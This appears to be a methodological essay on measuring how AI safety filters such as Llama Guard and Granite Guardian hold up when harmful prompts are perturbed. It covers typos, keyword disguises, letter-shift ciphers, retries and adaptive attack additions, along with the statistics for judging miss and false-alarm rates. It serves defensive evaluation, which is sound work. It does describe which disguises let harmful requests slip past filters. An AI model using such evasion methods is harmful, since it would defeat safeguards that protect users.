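Suppose adding typos to 100 harmful messages makes the filter miss 10 that it had caught and catch 10 that it had missed. The miss rate stays the same, although 20 verdicts have changed. It still correctly estimates how much harmful text gets through overall, but it doesn't show that someone could get ten of the blocked messages past the filter by adding a typo and trying again.

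*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* attached one harmless document to each harmful query. Llama Guard 3's miss rate hardly changed, because 50.4% of the flipped verdicts went from right to wrong and 49.6% went from wrong to right. Chat models show the same pattern. David and colleagues compared three models' responses to clean and misspelt malicious prompts. The model switched between refusing and answering in 27 of 294 pairs (9.2%), but fifteen switches were towards answering and twelve towards refusing, a net change of only 1%. Tran likewise found around fifty changed answers per model, although accuracy barely changed.

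A filter built on a language model may give different verdicts on identical text, so the perturbation doesn't cause every flip. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) resent the same clean cases to several systems, and the language models changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their verdicts. For such a filter, a 5% flip rate under typos would be weak evidence that typos affect its verdicts.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, handle this by subtracting the flip rate under a placebo that adds a space at the end of the text and collapses double spaces. They also ran each hosted system three times. If a filter might react to spacing, repeating the unaltered text is a safer baseline than the placebo.

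Random variation inflates a worst-of-k miss rate even more. Suppose a filter misses each harmful text 5% of the time, purely at random. Over five attempts, the share of texts it misses at least once is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

without any perturbation. For a filter like this, the tester should compare five altered versions with five runs of the clean text.

### One filter, several miss rates

Bassani and Sanchez tested fifteen models from 2023 and 2024. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B was the most downloaded of them. The table shows how many of the 100 harmful prompts it missed when each keyword contained one typo.

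| Version of the prompts | Missed, out of 100 | Sender that the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | Writes plainly |
| Missing letter | 11 | Makes this typo in every keyword and sends the message once |
| Extra letter | 6 | The same, with this typo |
| Neighbouring key | 13 | The same, with this typo |
| Swapped letters | 9 | The same, with this typo |
| Mixture | 8 | The same, with mixed typos |
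| Average of the five | 9.4 | Picks one of the five at random and sends the message once |
| Worst of the five | 20 | Tries all five versions, or knows which one will work |

The experiment didn't measure the miss rate for a careless typist, whose errors can fall on any word and leave most words intact. That rate is probably between the 1% for clean text and the 9.4% average.

The average and the worst-of-five rate are the two ends of a scale. If the filter misses m of the k versions of a prompt, a sender who tries j different versions at random gets at least one through with probability

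1 − C(k − m, j) / C(k, j)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging this over all the prompts gives the average miss rate when j = 1 and the worst-of-k rate when j = k. The five typo settings produced 47 misses in total, spread over 20 prompts. Depending on how those misses were distributed, a sender with two tries would succeed with between 12% and 15% of the prompts. A tester who publishes the verdict for every version lets readers work out the figure for whatever number of tries their service allows.

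Two sets of perturbations can have similar average miss rates but very different worst cases. Bassani and Sanchez also disguised the keywords in six ways, such as removing the vowels or replacing letters with digits. Llama Guard 3 8B missed an average of 9.0% of prompts under these disguises, slightly less than under typos, but it missed 32% under at least one of the six. (This figure is from the paper's table; the text gives 30%.) The worst case was higher than for typos partly because there were more disguises than types of typo, and partly because the disguises caused misses on different prompts, while the typos mostly caused misses on the same few.

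All these figures are for the filter alone. Bassani and Sanchez note that cleaning the input might remove some of the typo failures.

### How much a hundred prompts can show

A miss rate from 100 prompts is only an estimate of the rate on similar prompts. A good way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. For a share p of n texts, with z = 1.96, it runs between

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

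For 20 misses in 100, the interval is (0.219 ± 0.081) / 1.038, or 13% to 29%. It also works when a filter misses nothing. For no misses in 100, it runs from 0% to 3.7%, whereas the simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) gives 0% to 0%.

The 9.4% average comes from 500 verdicts on only 100 prompts, each tested in five versions, so the verdicts are not independent. If they were, the margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points either way. Because 20 prompts account for all 47 misses, the margin is between 3.8 and 4.9 points. The usual way to calculate it is a bootstrap. A program draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps all five versions of each prompt together, and recalculates the average. After a thousand draws, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

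Other groupings can matter just as much. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested filters that judge the actions of AI agents, using 1,220 labelled actions from only 58 user instructions. Translating one instruction into Turkish raised the share of its associated actions that a filter blocked from 12% to 92%. They resampled the 589 whole agent runs, but resampling the 58 instructions would have been more cautious.

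To find out whether a perturbation raised the miss rate, the tester should use the paired results. McNemar's exact test looks only at the texts whose verdict flipped. If the perturbation had no overall effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b + c flips, of which the smaller group has c, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

2 × [C(b + c, 0) + … + C(b + c, c)] / 2^(b + c)

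Bassani and Sanchez don't publish b and c, but Llama Guard 3 8B missed only one clean prompt, so there are only two possibilities. The model either missed the altered version of that prompt too (c = 0) or caught it (c = 1).

| Typo | Missed, clean → altered | Probability if c = 0 | Probability if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | 1 → 13 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Missing letter | 1 → 11 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
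| Swapped letters | 1 → 9 | 0.008 | 0.021 |
| Mixture | 1 → 8 | 0.016 | 0.039 |
| Extra letter | 1 → 6 | 0.063 | 0.125 |

With five tests, at least one probability could easily fall below the usual 0.05 by luck. Holm's correction allows for this by comparing the smallest probability with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Here, the increases for neighbouring keys and missing letters pass and the increase for extra letters fails, whatever the unpublished value of c. The other two results depend on c. *Style Over Substance* (2026) uses the same combination of tests to check whether added sentences changed safety verdicts.

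The rise from 1 to 6 with extra letters may well be real, but 100 prompts are too few to establish it, so failing the test doesn't show that extra letters are harmless. Small differences between perturbations are even less certain. Bassani and Sanchez call an increase of 10 points or more "severe" and a smaller one "moderate", so a difference of two prompts makes missing letters (up 10) severe and swapped letters (up 8) moderate.

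Sample size matters for Fernleaf's launch rule, which rejects the filter if any disguise raises the miss rate by more than 10 points. The 95% margin for a paired change is roughly

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If 12% of the harmful messages flip from caught to missed and 2% flip the other way, the miss rate rises by 10 points. The margin of error on that increase is 7 points with 100 messages and about 3 with 500. Fernleaf needs the larger set, and should decide in advance whether the limit applies to the estimate or to the upper end of its margin of error.

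### Filters that flag anything odd

IBM's four Granite Guardian models have the best typo results in Bassani and Sanchez's study on harmful prompts alone. Each cell in the table gives the miss rate on harmful prompts, then the false alarm rate on harmless ones.

| Filter | Clean | Average of five typos | Average of six keyword disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1%, 3% | 0%, 47.4% | 0%, 59.2% |
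| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0%, 1% | 0.8%, 13.4% | 0.3%, 38.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1%, 1% | 0.8%, 11.6% | 2.3%, 35.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1%, 1% | 2.2%, 14.4% | 1.2%, 36.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1%, 0% | 9.4%, 0.4% | 9.0%, 4.7% |

The five filters perform almost identically on clean prompts. When prompts are altered, the four Granite models catch nearly all the harmful ones, partly because they flag so many prompts overall. All four flagged at least 92% of the harmless prompts when digits replaced letters. Bassani and Sanchez conclude that these models have learned to treat disguised keywords as unsafe regardless of the prompt's meaning.

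How much false alarms matter depends on how rare harmful messages are. Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages with typos like these, and 100 of them are harmful. At the rates in the table, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B would catch 98 of the harmful messages and flag about 1,430 harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 8B would catch 91 and flag about 40, though the figure of 40 rests on only two false alarms in 500 trials and could be considerably higher. Seven extra catches may justify 1,400 extra flags if a flag only triggers a second, more careful check, but probably not if it blocks a pupil's homework question.

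False alarm rates are also essential for interpreting the cipher results. When every letter was shifted 13 places, Granite Guardian 3 8B missed only 4% of harmful prompts, but it also flagged 95% of harmless ones. A simple check is to subtract the false alarm rate from the share of harmful texts caught. A filter that can't distinguish harmful from harmless texts scores about zero.

| Filter | Cipher | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Difference |
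|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 13-place shift | 96% | 95% | 1 |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 13-place shift | 57% | 29% | 28 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 13-place shift | 26% | 3% | 23 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Character numbers for letters | 29% | 48% | −19 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Morse code | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Bassani and Sanchez say that filters can't understand enciphered requests. Most of their results fit that claim, but the differences of 28 and 23 points suggest that two of the filters could partly decode the letter shift. Granite Guardian 3 8B would have ranked far above both on miss rate alone.

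The Granite models missed 3% to 9% of harmful prompts reworded with euphemisms and hints, while Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32%. Better training may explain this, as Bassani and Sanchez suggest, but they didn't test harmless prompts written in the same indirect style, so the Granite models might also flag many of those.

### How newer filters do

Oblakov and colleagues compared fifteen filters in September 2026, several released that year. They used Russian requests altered in eight ways, including random capitals, inserted symbols, spelling in Latin letters and informal rewording. Their company, HiveTraceLab, wrote the test and used it while developing its own filter, so the result probably overstates how well that filter performs. They ran each filter once and give no confidence intervals for the comparison. The table shows seven of the fifteen filters.

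| Filter | Miss rate, clean → altered | False alarm rate, altered |
|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% → 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8% → 15% | 5% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety | 10% → 16% | 11% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 10% → 21% | 3% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 13% → 24% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% → 38% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% → 16% | 24% |

Across all fifteen filters, miss rates on altered requests ranged from 13% to 41% and false alarm rates from 3% to 24%. The miss rate rose for twelve filters and fell for the three Llama Guard models. It fell most for Llama Guard 4, which also had the highest false alarm rate, 24%. This looks like the Granite pattern again. Llama Guard 4's false alarm rate on clean requests was 7%, but that was measured on a different mix of harmless texts, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

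Newer filters therefore have the same problem, but we can't tell from the figures whether they are better than the models in Bassani and Sanchez's study. Llama Guard 3 8B, which appears in both studies, missed 1% of clean harmful prompts in the English test and 43% in the Russian one, so the choice of prompts and language matters more than the perturbations do. In *TRACE* (2026), which tested eighteen filters, the ShieldGemma models had far more false alarms than missed harmful texts. In Bassani and Sanchez's test, by contrast, the two ShieldGemma models missed more than a quarter of the clean harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Like the older study, *TRACE* found that harm is hard to detect in encoded prompts.

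Demirkiran and Ernstberger's results from October 2026 look more encouraging, but they altered only the user's request and not the action being judged. Across six English rewordings of the request, one of which had typos in 8% of eligible words, no general-purpose model's flip rate exceeded its placebo rate by more than 1.4 percentage points. Four models built to judge agents' actions averaged between 1.3 and 3.5 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave identical verdicts in all 3,660 comparisons when the researchers withheld the request, so its stability shows only that its verdicts did not depend on the altered text, whereas a content filter has no other evidence to judge.

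### Why a fixed list can't bound an attacker

Let L be the fixed list of perturbations and A the larger set of all changes an attacker could make. Any text that gets through under a change in L also gets through under a change in A, so

worst miss rate over L ≤ worst miss rate over A

The score on the list is therefore only a minimum for what an attacker with enough tries could achieve. Testing more prompts narrows the interval around that score but doesn't show how far an attacker could exceed it. An exhaustive check like the one in *Robust Encodings* does give a maximum, but only for the changes it covers.

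Bassani and Sanchez tested one published family of attack texts, then reworded it while keeping its logic. The worst-of-five miss rates of the four Granite models rose from 0–2% to 29–98%. Bassani and Sanchez suspect that the models had seen the original texts or similar ones in training. When a program adapted its additions to each filter, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 54 of the 100 prompts after the smallest addition tried, compared with 20 for the worst of five typos. Granite Guardian 3 8B missed 32 and 2, respectively.

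They say their test has only "negative predictive power". A failure proves that a weakness exists, but a pass doesn't prove that the filter is robust. If Fernleaf's filter passes, Fernleaf can say that the filter handled the listed changes on messages like those in the test, but not that 95% of determined attackers will fail.

### What to report

A complete report on a perturbation test includes:

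- the claim, the senders it covers and those it leaves out
- the filter's version, its instructions, the threshold, and the clean text that determined the threshold
- the normaliser and everything else that runs before the filter, with results on raw and normalised text
- the source and number of harmful and harmless texts, and how many the validity check removed
- the miss rate and false alarm rate for clean text and for each perturbation at each severity, with intervals
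- the number of flips in each direction, and the flip rate when the same text runs twice
- any worst-of-k rate together with k
- the weights behind any average
- the verdict on every version of every text, under an identifying number if the text itself is too harmful to publish

Some omissions are serious enough to make the main result unreliable:

- **No harmless texts.** A filter that flags everything would get a perfect score. Baszta's test of its normaliser had this gap.
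- **One pooled average.** HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 12.3% of altered harmful requests overall, but 30.7% of those with informal rewording. When its developers changed the training mix, its F1 on altered requests barely moved, from 0.849 to 0.852. Under one perturbation, typing with the wrong keyboard layout, the miss rate had doubled from 6.1% to 12.5% and the false alarm rate had fallen from 35.8% to 26.2%.
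- **Unstated preprocessing.** A flip rate of zero could come from a robust filter or from a normaliser that removed the change first.
- **A separate threshold for each perturbation.** The results describe a service that somehow knows how each message was altered.
- **Only the texts that fooled a filter.** Even another filter's miss rate then depends on how similar the two filters are.
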